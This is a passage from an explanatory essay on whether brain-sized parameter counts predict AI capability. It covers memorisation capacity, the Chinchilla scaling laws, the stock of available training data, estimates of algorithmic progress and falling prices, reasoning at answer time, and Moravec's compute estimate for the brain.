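To separate the two, they brought in a reference model, which had trained on much more text and so had learned the general patterns of the language. They then calculated

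memorised bits = (bits needed to encode a text with the reference model) − (bits needed with both models).

If the tested model helps encode a sentence that the reference model predicts poorly, the tested model must have stored something about that particular sentence. Anything the reference model can also predict counts as general knowledge.

On small datasets, the models mostly memorised. A model's predictions of new text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because a model without room to store every example separately has to store what the examples have in common, which also helps with examples it has never seen.

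If this is correct, extra storage can limit a model's capability when the amount of data stays the same, because the model has less need to find general rules. A similar cause may explain why Nakamura and colleagues saw mathematics scores drop with too many experts, though they did not measure memorisation directly.

Commercial models are trained on far more text than they could memorise. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store 3.6 gigabytes, roughly a two-thousandth of that. Most of what such a model learns must therefore be general patterns and often-repeated facts. Its capacity limits how many of these it can keep, but its parameter count does not measure how useful those patterns and facts are.

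### Skilled models with far fewer parameters than synapses

Skilled work does not require a brain-sized parameter count either. In February 2026, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro, a model for scientific work that anyone can download. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026) gives its size as one trillion parameters, in a mixture of 512 experts. The model uses eight experts at a time, which together have about 22 billion parameters. Its developers say it can do more than 100 specialised tasks in chemistry, materials science, biology and the earth sciences.

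A trillion parameters is 1 per cent of the textbook number of synapses, and 22 billion is about 0.02 per cent. At two bytes per parameter, the whole model takes up 2,000 gigabytes, or 1/2,500 of the memory Buttazzo thought a self-aware machine would need.

The same laboratory has since released a smaller model, *Intern-S2-Preview*, with 35 billion parameters. Its model card reports strong results in several scientific fields and attributes them to training on hundreds of professional tasks, from the first stage of training to the last. The card also describes the model as the first open one to combine good general abilities with the generation of crystal structures for new materials. These are the developers' own descriptions, and doing well on scientific tasks is far from having every ability a person has. But the model can help with chemistry, while the Kuaishou test model, with 3,000 times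 as many parameters, could only estimate the chance of a click.

Some abilities may still require many more parameters than today's models have. Knowledge of rare facts is the clearest candidate, because each fact takes up space and general rules help little in recalling it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimates the undisclosed sizes of models by testing how many obscure facts they know. The experiments show no such simple relation between size and reasoning ability. A model's score depends on how many parameters it uses at a time, how much data it trained on and how its designers arranged its storage, and a synapse count measures none of these.

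## The data and computation needed to train a large model

Memory for 100 trillion parameters is useless until training sets their values. The computation this takes grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, so a forecaster who knows only how much memory a model fills cannot tell how much computation the training took or how well it went.

### What one training step costs

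Developers train a language model on text they already have. In each step, the computer runs the model over a batch of passages, and at every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss measures how poor these predictions were. For a single token it is

loss = −ln(probability given to the token that actually came next).

The loss on the correct token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it one hundredth. The computer averages the loss over the batch, then works backwards through the layers to find how a slight change in each parameter would change that average. It nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next batch. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) normally trained the models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* for 250,000 such steps, with about half a million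 tokens in each batch.

They estimated the total computation with a formula that developers still use:

C = 6ND.

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. An appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, explains the factor of 6. The forward pass uses one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, the same as when a finished model writes text, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass adds about 4 more, because it requires two calculations of about the same size as the forward pass, one for the parameters and one for the numbers that pass between layers. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

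The formula leaves out the computation for comparing tokens with one another in the attention step. Kaplan and colleagues calculate that this adds a fraction equal to the passage's length in tokens divided by 12 times the model's width. For a model 8,192 numbers wide, passages of 8,192 tokens add 8 per cent. Passages as long as a novel would more than double the computation. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) keeps the factor of 6 but includes this term.

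### How to divide a budget

With C fixed, a larger model has to train on less text. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, they recommended training a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice, and by 2021 most of the largest models had trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

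In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind tested that advice by training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. For every budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size. Smaller models had too few parameters to make good use of their text, and larger ones had too little text. The team then measured how the best size changed as the budget grew. All three methods indicated that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, so a tenfold budget calls for roughly 3.2 times as much of each. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter.

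They also fitted a formula for the loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word can't always be guessed. The second term is the penalty for a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for finite data. Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to the results. More memory can shrink only the second term. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) sets both exponents to one third, so eight times as many parameters halve the second term and leave the third unchanged. If parameters and data grow together in the best proportion, halving the loss above E takes 64 times as much compute.

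### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind's existing model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters. The new analysis suggested that this was about four times too many for the compute used to train it. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and over four times the training text. The scores are percentages.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
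|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| 62 varied tasks (BIG-bench) | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| Harder reading comprehension (RACE-h) | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| Facts from memory (Natural Questions) | 24.5 | 31.5 |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 exam subjects and worse in four. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes and Gopher 560, so ranking them by memory would put the weaker model first. The last row is the most surprising, since extra parameters help most with recalling facts. Gopher had room for more facts but was trained on too little text to fill it.

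The test was imperfect because Chinchilla used a better training procedure and split text into tokens slightly differently, and its larger training set was more likely to contain some of the test material. Hoffmann and colleagues also point out that they had only two comparable runs at this scale. Even so, small changes in procedure seem unlikely to explain such a wide lead by a much smaller model.

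### What became of the rule of 20

The finding that parameters and data should grow together has held up fairly well. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the third method, the fitted formula, and found it faulty. Its margins of error were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, when the original team had probably run fewer than 500. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the published constants were too heavily rounded. After correction, the third method agreed with the other two. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results hold under all three possible interpretations of the original paper's parameter counts.

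Kaplan and colleagues had reached very different advice, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes most of the gap to how they counted parameters. They left out the parameters that turn tokens into lists of numbers, which make up a large share of a small model, and most of their models were small.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has held up less well. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) reports that the best ratio of data to parameters varies less when data is measured in bytes instead of tokens, because tokens differ in length. *Skaling* (2026) finds that the best number of tokens per parameter falls as compute budgets grow. For a budget of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, its formula gives 20 to 40, while Hoffmann's formula, fitted to the same set of models, gives about 380. *Neural Scaling Universality* also used that set but concluded that the ratio stays constant.

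In practice, developers train on far more text than the rule's 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for someone who wants the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that will run its model billions of times also cares about the cost of each answer, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives the example of Google's Gemma-7B, trained on about 857 tokens per parameter, and argues that long training is even more worthwhile when a model makes several attempts at each question. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) surveyed 257 models and found a median of 210 tokens per parameter for dense models of 10 to 100 billion parameters and 1,040 for those of 1 to 10 billion.

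### A dense model the size of a brain

Take the textbook figure of 10^14 synapses and give each one parameter in a dense model. The old rule then asks for

D = 20 × 10^14 = 2 × 10^15 tokens

C = 6 × 10^14 × 2 × 10^15 = 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP.

Storing the model is much easier than training it. At two bytes each, its parameters take up 200,000 gigabytes, about 2 per cent of the memory in the Frontier supercomputer. Training it would take about 38,000 years at 10^18 operations per second, roughly the speed of the Sunway supercomputer's brain-scale runs in 2022.

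AI companies now have much faster machines. The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The brain-sized run would be 2,400 times as large. Developers seldom publish such figures, and some runs of 2026 were probably bigger, but the brain-sized run would still be 1,200 times as large as one of 10^27 FLOP. The largest data centre Epoch AI knows of, built by Amazon for Anthropic in Indiana, is equivalent to about 700,000 H100 chips. At 40 per cent of their peak speed for 16-bit numbers, those chips would take about 137 years to complete the brain-sized run. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) expected a Microsoft site to manage over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027, which would cut the time to a decade or two.

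Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Five more years of growth at that rate, starting from Grok 4 in 2025, would close the gap, but the data would be harder to find.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much text people have put online. They multiplied the size of Google's index, around 250 billion pages, by about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and a quarter of a token per byte. Allowing for uncertainty in each number, they got a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 to 2,100 trillion. Much of this is junk, and they assumed that developers could use 10 to 40 per cent of it. But developers can train a model on good text more than once, and the researchers assumed that this multiplies the stock by up to five. The two adjustments roughly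 cancel and leave an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

The brain-sized model needs five times that, or 2 × 10^15 tokens. One Microsoft model was trained on 30 trillion, according to notes by the researcher Glenn Lockwood. Paying people to write the rest would also be too slow. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year. At that rate, the full 2 × 10^15 tokens would take 23 years.

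At the old ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 400 trillion tokens are enough to train a dense model with 20 trillion parameters, a fifth of the textbook synapse count. Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest training runs to reach this 400-trillion-token limit between 2026 and 2032.

### Sparse models and other kinds of data

In a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the active parameters, because the computer does no arithmetic with the rest. The table compares the dense case with a model that stores 10^14 parameters and uses 2.2 per cent of them at a time, the same share as in Intern-S1-Pro.

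| Model with 10^14 stored parameters | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 20 tokens per parameter | 2 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^30 |
| Dense, 210 per parameter | 2.1 × 10^16 | 1.3 × 10^31 |
| Mixture, 20 per active parameter | 4.4 × 10^13 | 5.8 × 10^26 |
| Mixture, 20 per stored parameter | 2 × 10^15 | 2.6 × 10^28 |
| Mixture, 1,640 per active parameter | 3.6 × 10^15 | 4.8 × 10^28 |

The third row needs about as much computation as Grok 4, which is within reach of today's companies. It is the least believable row because it has only 44 trillion tokens for 100 trillion parameters, so most of the model's experts would be trained on very little text. The fourth row follows Nakamura and colleagues, whose models did best at mathematics with about 20 tokens per stored parameter. The last row uses the median for mixtures in the *Latent Feedback* survey. Both of these rows need at least 25 times less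 computation than the first, but no less data.

Images and video could supply some of the data. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the world's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. With the usable text, the total is almost exactly 2 × 10^15 tokens. But adding these together assumes that a token of video teaches a model as much as a token of text, and Villalobos and colleagues doubted that images and video would prevent a shortage. Private messages and closed social networks hold perhaps another 2,000 trillion tokens, but companies could not use them without a grave breach of privacy.

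Models can also write their own training text. A model with 100 billion active parameters, using two operations per parameter for each token, could write 2 × 10^15 tokens with 4 × 10^26 FLOP. That is a three-thousandth of the computation needed to train on those tokens. It is unclear whether a model would learn anything new from this text. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained repeatedly on their own output became more uniform and less realistic. Synthetic data has worked best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, programming and games. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, learned board games entirely by playing against itself.

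Reinforcement learning builds on such checks. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. C = 6ND fits reinforcement learning poorly because much of the computation goes into producing the attempts. Lockwood writes that in the largest reinforcement-learning job for the Microsoft model, 4,096 chips generated attempts and only 768 updated the parameters.

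The loss formula doesn't capture this kind of training either. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports how well the company's models predict text, and warns that step-by-step reasoning does not improve this measure although it greatly improves what a model can do. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on it though they are almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training. GPT-4.5, the exception, was a much larger model, but OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic, according to Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

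### People learn from far less

People learn from far less data than these calculations call for. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 270 million tokens by the age of 20. Chinchilla was trained on 5,000 times as much, and the brain-sized model would need 7 million times as much. Second Thoughts' blog post *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* makes a similar comparison, between teenagers and Waymo's self-driving cars, and puts the teenagers at 10,000 times faster in learning to drive. If brains can learn so much from so little data, the rule of 20 describes today's training methods and can't be used to work out what learning requires.

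The usual reply is that the comparison leaves out most of what a person has learned from. A teenager starts driving lessons with 16 years of practice at seeing, moving and judging distances. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits of raw data per second. That adds up to 4 × 10^17 bits over 20 years of waking life, several times more than in 2 × 10^15 tokens of text. But most of this data is repetitive, since one moment looks much like the next. People born blind don't receive the largest part of it and still learn to talk and reason well, so the volume of data can't be the whole explanation.

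Evolution also contributed, since infants are born with a brain already organised for seeing, hearing and picking up language. But the human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, and setting 10^14 synapses to 4.7 bits apiece would take nearly 80,000 times more information. Genes can therefore pass on a plan of the brain, rules for learning and some instincts, but not the settings of individual synapses. The nearest equivalent in AI is the design of the network and its training method, which human engineers provide. How much of evolution's long search they would have to repeat is an open question, and one version of the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast assumes they would have to repeat all of it.

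The brain's size might explain part of the difference, because Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models learn more from each token. If the loss formula has exponents of one third and the best ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10^14 parameters would match Chinchilla's loss after about 200 billion tokens, a seventh of what Chinchilla needed. Even an infinitely large model would need an eighth, which is still 600 times as many tokens as a person hears and reads by the age of 20. People may not need to predict text as well as Chinchilla does, but on these figures the brain's advantage must come mostly from how it learns and what it learns from.

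### From a synapse count to a training budget

With 20 tokens per parameter, C = 6ND becomes C = 120N², so any error in the synapse count is squared in the compute estimate. Buttazzo's 10^15 synapses would require 1.2 × 10^32 FLOP, a hundred times as much as the textbook count. Landauer's estimate of an adult's memories would fit in 500 million parameters, and training those would take 3 × 10^19 FLOP, a small fraction of what GPT-3 used.

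The formula also has to be extrapolated far beyond the models used to fit it. The largest models behind Hoffmann and colleagues' curves had 16 billion parameters, and a brain-sized one would have 6,000 times as many. Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute budgets, which would favour smaller models and more text. *Skaling* points in the opposite direction. Such fits can also be fragile. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), two sets of training runs used the same text but covered different combinations of model size and amount of data. They gave estimates of 0.41 and 1.13 for E, the loss that no amount of training can remove.

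It isn't clear whether a dense or a sparse model better matches a brain, where only some neurons are active at any moment. In the table above, that choice alone changes the compute by a factor of 25 to 2,000.

Even with an exact synapse count and a reliable formula, a forecaster could work out only the best way to train a model of that size. The forecaster would still not know whether that model could do what a person does, or whether a much smaller one could too. Answering those questions requires knowing which abilities a model has at a given loss. OpenAI has watched its own models' losses fall since GPT-3.5, and reports that it was not at all clear beforehand which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

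## How better algorithms change what hardware can do

The estimate of 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP for training a dense model the size of a brain assumes 2022 training methods. Researchers keep improving those methods, so the same computer can train a better model this year than it could last year.

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. It comes from better network designs and training procedures, and most studies also count better training data. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. Suppose the compute needed falls threefold a year, and a company's machine can do 10^25 FLOP in one training run. After a year of progress, the same run achieves what would have taken 3 × 10^25 FLOP with the old methods, and after two years, 9 × 10^25. If the company also quadruples its hardware in those two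 years, its effective compute grows 36-fold.

### Matching AlexNet with less computation

AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) examined how much compute later networks needed to match it. They trained each network until it reached 79.1 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. They then calculated the compute used by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images processed.

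The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less compute to match AlexNet's accuracy than AlexNet itself had used. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as many operations. The compute needed had halved every 16 months, while Moore's law would have brought only an 11-fold improvement over the whole period. Between 2012 and 2018, the gain from better algorithms was 25-fold, and the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. Hernandez and Brown multiplied these two figures to estimate that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. Ajeya Cotra's forecast later drew on the AlexNet result.

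The method is simple because it compares networks that people have trained, but small choices affect the result. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The choice of target accuracy matters more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated that the compute needed for 60 per cent accuracy on the first guess halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88 per cent halved every 20 days.

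### A threefold gain each year for language models

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, worked from published results instead of new training runs. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that developers had tested on Wikipedia articles or on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. They then took Hoffmann's formula for the loss and replaced the number of parameters N and of tokens D with effective quantities that grow every year:

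N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y0))

D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y0)).

Y is the year a model came out, Y0 is a reference year, and a and b are the rates of progress. A later model is therefore treated as if it were larger and trained on more data. Since compute is proportional to N times D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b. In the best fit, the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

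If this kind of growth held from 2014 to 2023, it would amount to a gain of about 22,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a millionfold in the same years, so effective compute would have grown about 22 billion-fold, with hardware and spending contributing more than algorithms. Ho and colleagues were wary of the 22,000-fold figure because nothing in their data directly showed a gain of even 10,000-fold. They also could not tell how much of the gain came from better methods and how much from better training text.

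A more basic problem is that the formula assumes all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that some have better methods than others, and that developers choose how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If those with the best methods also use the most data, a statistician will attribute some of the methods' success to the data and underestimate algorithmic progress. But a developer with better methods may decide that it can beat its rivals with less data, which would lead the statistician to overestimate progress. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 per cent a year was estimated as 16.5 per cent in a case of the first kind and 93 per cent in a case of the second.

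Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues overestimate the rate of progress. Experiments that hold the methods fixed give an exponent of about 0.37 for the effect of data on loss, while Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. This exponent is in the denominator of their logarithmic growth rate, so correcting it would make that rate nine times smaller, and threefold growth a year would become about 13 per cent. Whitfill calls this very much a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

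### Two large changes that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but making all the changes at once gave only a 7.9-fold difference. Even with generous allowances for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenization, the total stayed under 100-fold.

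The missing gains seem to come from changes that help more as models grow. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read a text one token at a time and carry forward a fixed-size summary. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses attention to look back at all earlier tokens. The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, none above 29 million parameters. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one.

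They extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance of parameters and data (Kaplan to Chinchilla) | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88 per cent of the total, which is equivalent to 2.1-fold a year. At 10^16 FLOP, however, the gain may be only 20-fold, which is less than the gain expected from a decade of Moore's law. A person with one small computer has therefore benefited far less from new algorithms than a company with a data centre.

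This undermines the simple picture in which effective compute is a product of two separate numbers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the problem with an extreme case. The usual model sets capability equal to A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T.

If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further adds nothing without more compute.

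The measured rate also depends on the older model used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that get larger over time, with no new algorithms. Their efficiency seems to improve by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs. But they are twice as efficient as dense transformers at every size, so by that comparison the rate of progress is zero.

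The extrapolation is long, though. Anson Ho, the 2024 study's first author, discusses an earlier version of the experiments in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and objects that the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP. That is five orders of magnitude short of the 2023 budget. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, so better LSTM tuning might narrow the gap. The factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000 also remains unexplained.

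### Better text

Part of that factor may come from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on different combinations of the two. They tested the models on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed for the same results by a factor of 12, while switching recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

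The 2019 dataset had about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 one drew on scrapes of the whole web and used a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model. Both changes together yielded a 1.57-fold gain a year, or about 15-fold in six years. Multiplying the separate gains, 12 and 3.7, would give 44-fold, so here too the gains overlap.

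Patel and Han doubt that data quality matters as much for the largest models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. They also think that measuring work on model design by the compute it saves understates its value, because much of that work went into keeping very large training runs from breaking down.

Better data also makes "a fixed level of performance" harder to define. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, compares Qwen3, which trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and test-style questions, with the older Llama 2, which trained mostly on random web pages. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008. It is reasonable that nobody tests for this, but it means that some of the measured progress comes from choosing training data to match what the tests measure.

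Ho reviewed this literature and found estimates of progress from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess, which includes the training that follows the initial training on text, is about tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead estimated how much capability a fixed budget gains each year, and its estimates spanned a 16-fold range. It seems safe to say that progress has been fast for developers who also kept scaling up, but the familiar figure of threefold a year is much less certain.

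### What a falling price includes

Algorithmic progress lowers the price buyers pay for answers. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached that score for 0.04 cents per question.

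Epoch AI took five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games and looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date. The calculation counts all the tokens a model uses, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report, so a model with a low price per token but long outputs doesn't look cheaper than it is. Real customers save less than this method suggests, because they don't switch to the cheapest model every time one comes out.

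This is the price of using a model, not of training it. Cheaper chips or lower profit margins can reduce it even if the model needs just as many operations. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall 75-fold a year when a score is first reached and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up.

Smaller models need fewer operations per answer, but often because the developer used more compute to train them. The developer can train a small model for much longer than usual, or have it learn from the output of a large one, which is known as distillation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting running costs tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Forecasters therefore can't infer from a lower price that the capability now needs less hardware to create,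 since it may have needed more.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the remaining cause, better training methods and data. They found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To remove the effect of profit margins, they looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and offer, so competition keeps prices close to costs. They then divided by the fall in chip prices, which left about threefold a year, still including the effect of distillation. If that threefold also applied to Epoch AI's 13-fold figure, chips, margins and other causes would make up a factor of about four, but the two studies cover different periods and tests.

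| Study | What it holds fixed | What falls | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | Training compute | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on text | Training compute | 2.7-fold |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | Loss on text, extrapolated | Training compute | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | Score on easy tests | Training compute | 1.6-fold |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Benchmark score | Running cost, adjusted for chips and margins | about 3-fold |
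| Roodman and Bye | Benchmark score | Price | 13-fold |

### Practice on problems with checkable answers

None of the training-compute estimates in the table fully covers reinforcement learning, which developers apply after a model has learned to predict text. It reinforces the attempts that a program marks as correct, so nobody has to write out solutions for the model to copy. Over many thousands of problems, the model comes to favour habits that lead to right answers, such as checking its work or starting again after a mistake.

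Afterwards the model has the same number of parameters, takes up the same amount of memory and needs the same number of operations per token. A forecaster who knew only those figures would think nothing had changed. *The Price of Progress* found that gains in competition mathematics and in fixing software depended much less on higher running costs than gains on science questions did, and suggests reinforcement learning as one explanation. Patel and Han also attribute many of the gains of the past two years to reinforcement learning.

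Reinforcement learning uses compute, sometimes a lot. Companies publish so little about how much they use that, according to Ho, nobody can work out a reliable trend. Some recent gains may have come from a one-off increase in this compute. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, warned that progress might slow once reinforcement learning was using all the compute available.

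### More computation for each answer

A trained model can also give better answers if it writes out its reasoning first. A model with 20 billion active parameters needs about 4 × 10^10 operations per token, ignoring attention, so a direct answer of 200 tokens takes about 8 × 10^12 operations. Writing 20,000 tokens of reasoning first takes about 100 times as many. The extra text lets the model split a problem into steps, each of which can build on earlier ones.

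Another way is to make many attempts. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4 per cent.

Having a model attempt the same problem many times is useful only if something can pick out the right attempt, as a proof checker or a set of software tests can. Without a checker, one can take the most common answer, but that fails when the model makes the same mistake most of the time.

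Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute. The move also made models more expensive to run. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a puzzle test. *The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of running the best models on benchmarks has risen 3-fold to 18-fold a year, even though the cost of reaching any given score has fallen. About half the measured progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending per question.

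That does not hold for every kind of task. Redwood Research measured how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete was growing, then counted only results under a cost limit. Even under the strictest limit, the length still doubled about every three months.

Whether a computer is powerful enough therefore depends partly on how long it has to answer. With the same stored parameters, a reasoning model can give a better answer on a slow machine than on a fast one if it is given enough extra time on the slow machine. Buttazzo thought the slow machine would reach the same result as the fast one, only later.

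### A requirement that keeps changing

The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the best models overall by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Such a card has a few tens of gigabytes of memory. A forecaster who assumed that an ability required a data centre as large as the one used for the first model to have it would soon have been wrong, even if graphics cards had not improved.

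The same applies to a requirement taken from the brain. Suppose that 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP, or 2,400 times what Grok 4 used, really was the compute needed with the methods of 2025. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the wait depends on how fast the requirement falls:

| Fall in compute needed per year | Years to wait |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8 |
| 1.6-fold | 3.7 |
| 3-fold | 2.9 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 |

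The table is based on the assumption that algorithms and compute are independent, but the work on scale suggests they are not. Someone whose hardware stays the same could wait much longer than threefold progress implies, because some gains appear only in larger training runs. Ho and colleagues similarly warn that their results are not good evidence that very small models could match much larger ones if developers used every modern method.

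The hardware an ability requires depends on the year, on how much the developer trains the model to reduce the hardware needed to run it, and on how long the user will wait for an answer. Memory or compute estimates based on the size of the brain don't account for these factors. For example, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in the seven years after 2012.

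## Forecasts that count computation instead of memory

Most forecasters who compare computers with the brain count operations per second, not bytes of memory. Moravec began doing so in the 1970s. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used the brain to estimate the computation needed to train an AI as well as to run one. Her report, usually called Biological Anchors, became one of the best-known AI timelines of the early 2020s, and critics have since compared its assumptions with what happened.

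### Moravec's thousand-dollar brain

Moravec scaled up from the retina and estimated the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. With 100 billion neurons, that is 1,000 instructions per second per neuron. Moravec conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. His figure assumed an efficient program that does the same job as a group of about a thousand neurons without simulating each cell. Simulating the cells takes far more computation, which is one reason the K computer's simulation ran so slowly.

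Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second. That is a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Deep Blue and Kasparov played about equally well, so the two figures agree if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. Moravec found that plausible but had no separate measurement of it. If his estimate had been ten times higher, he could have reconciled it with the chess result by assuming that Kasparov used a three-hundredth.

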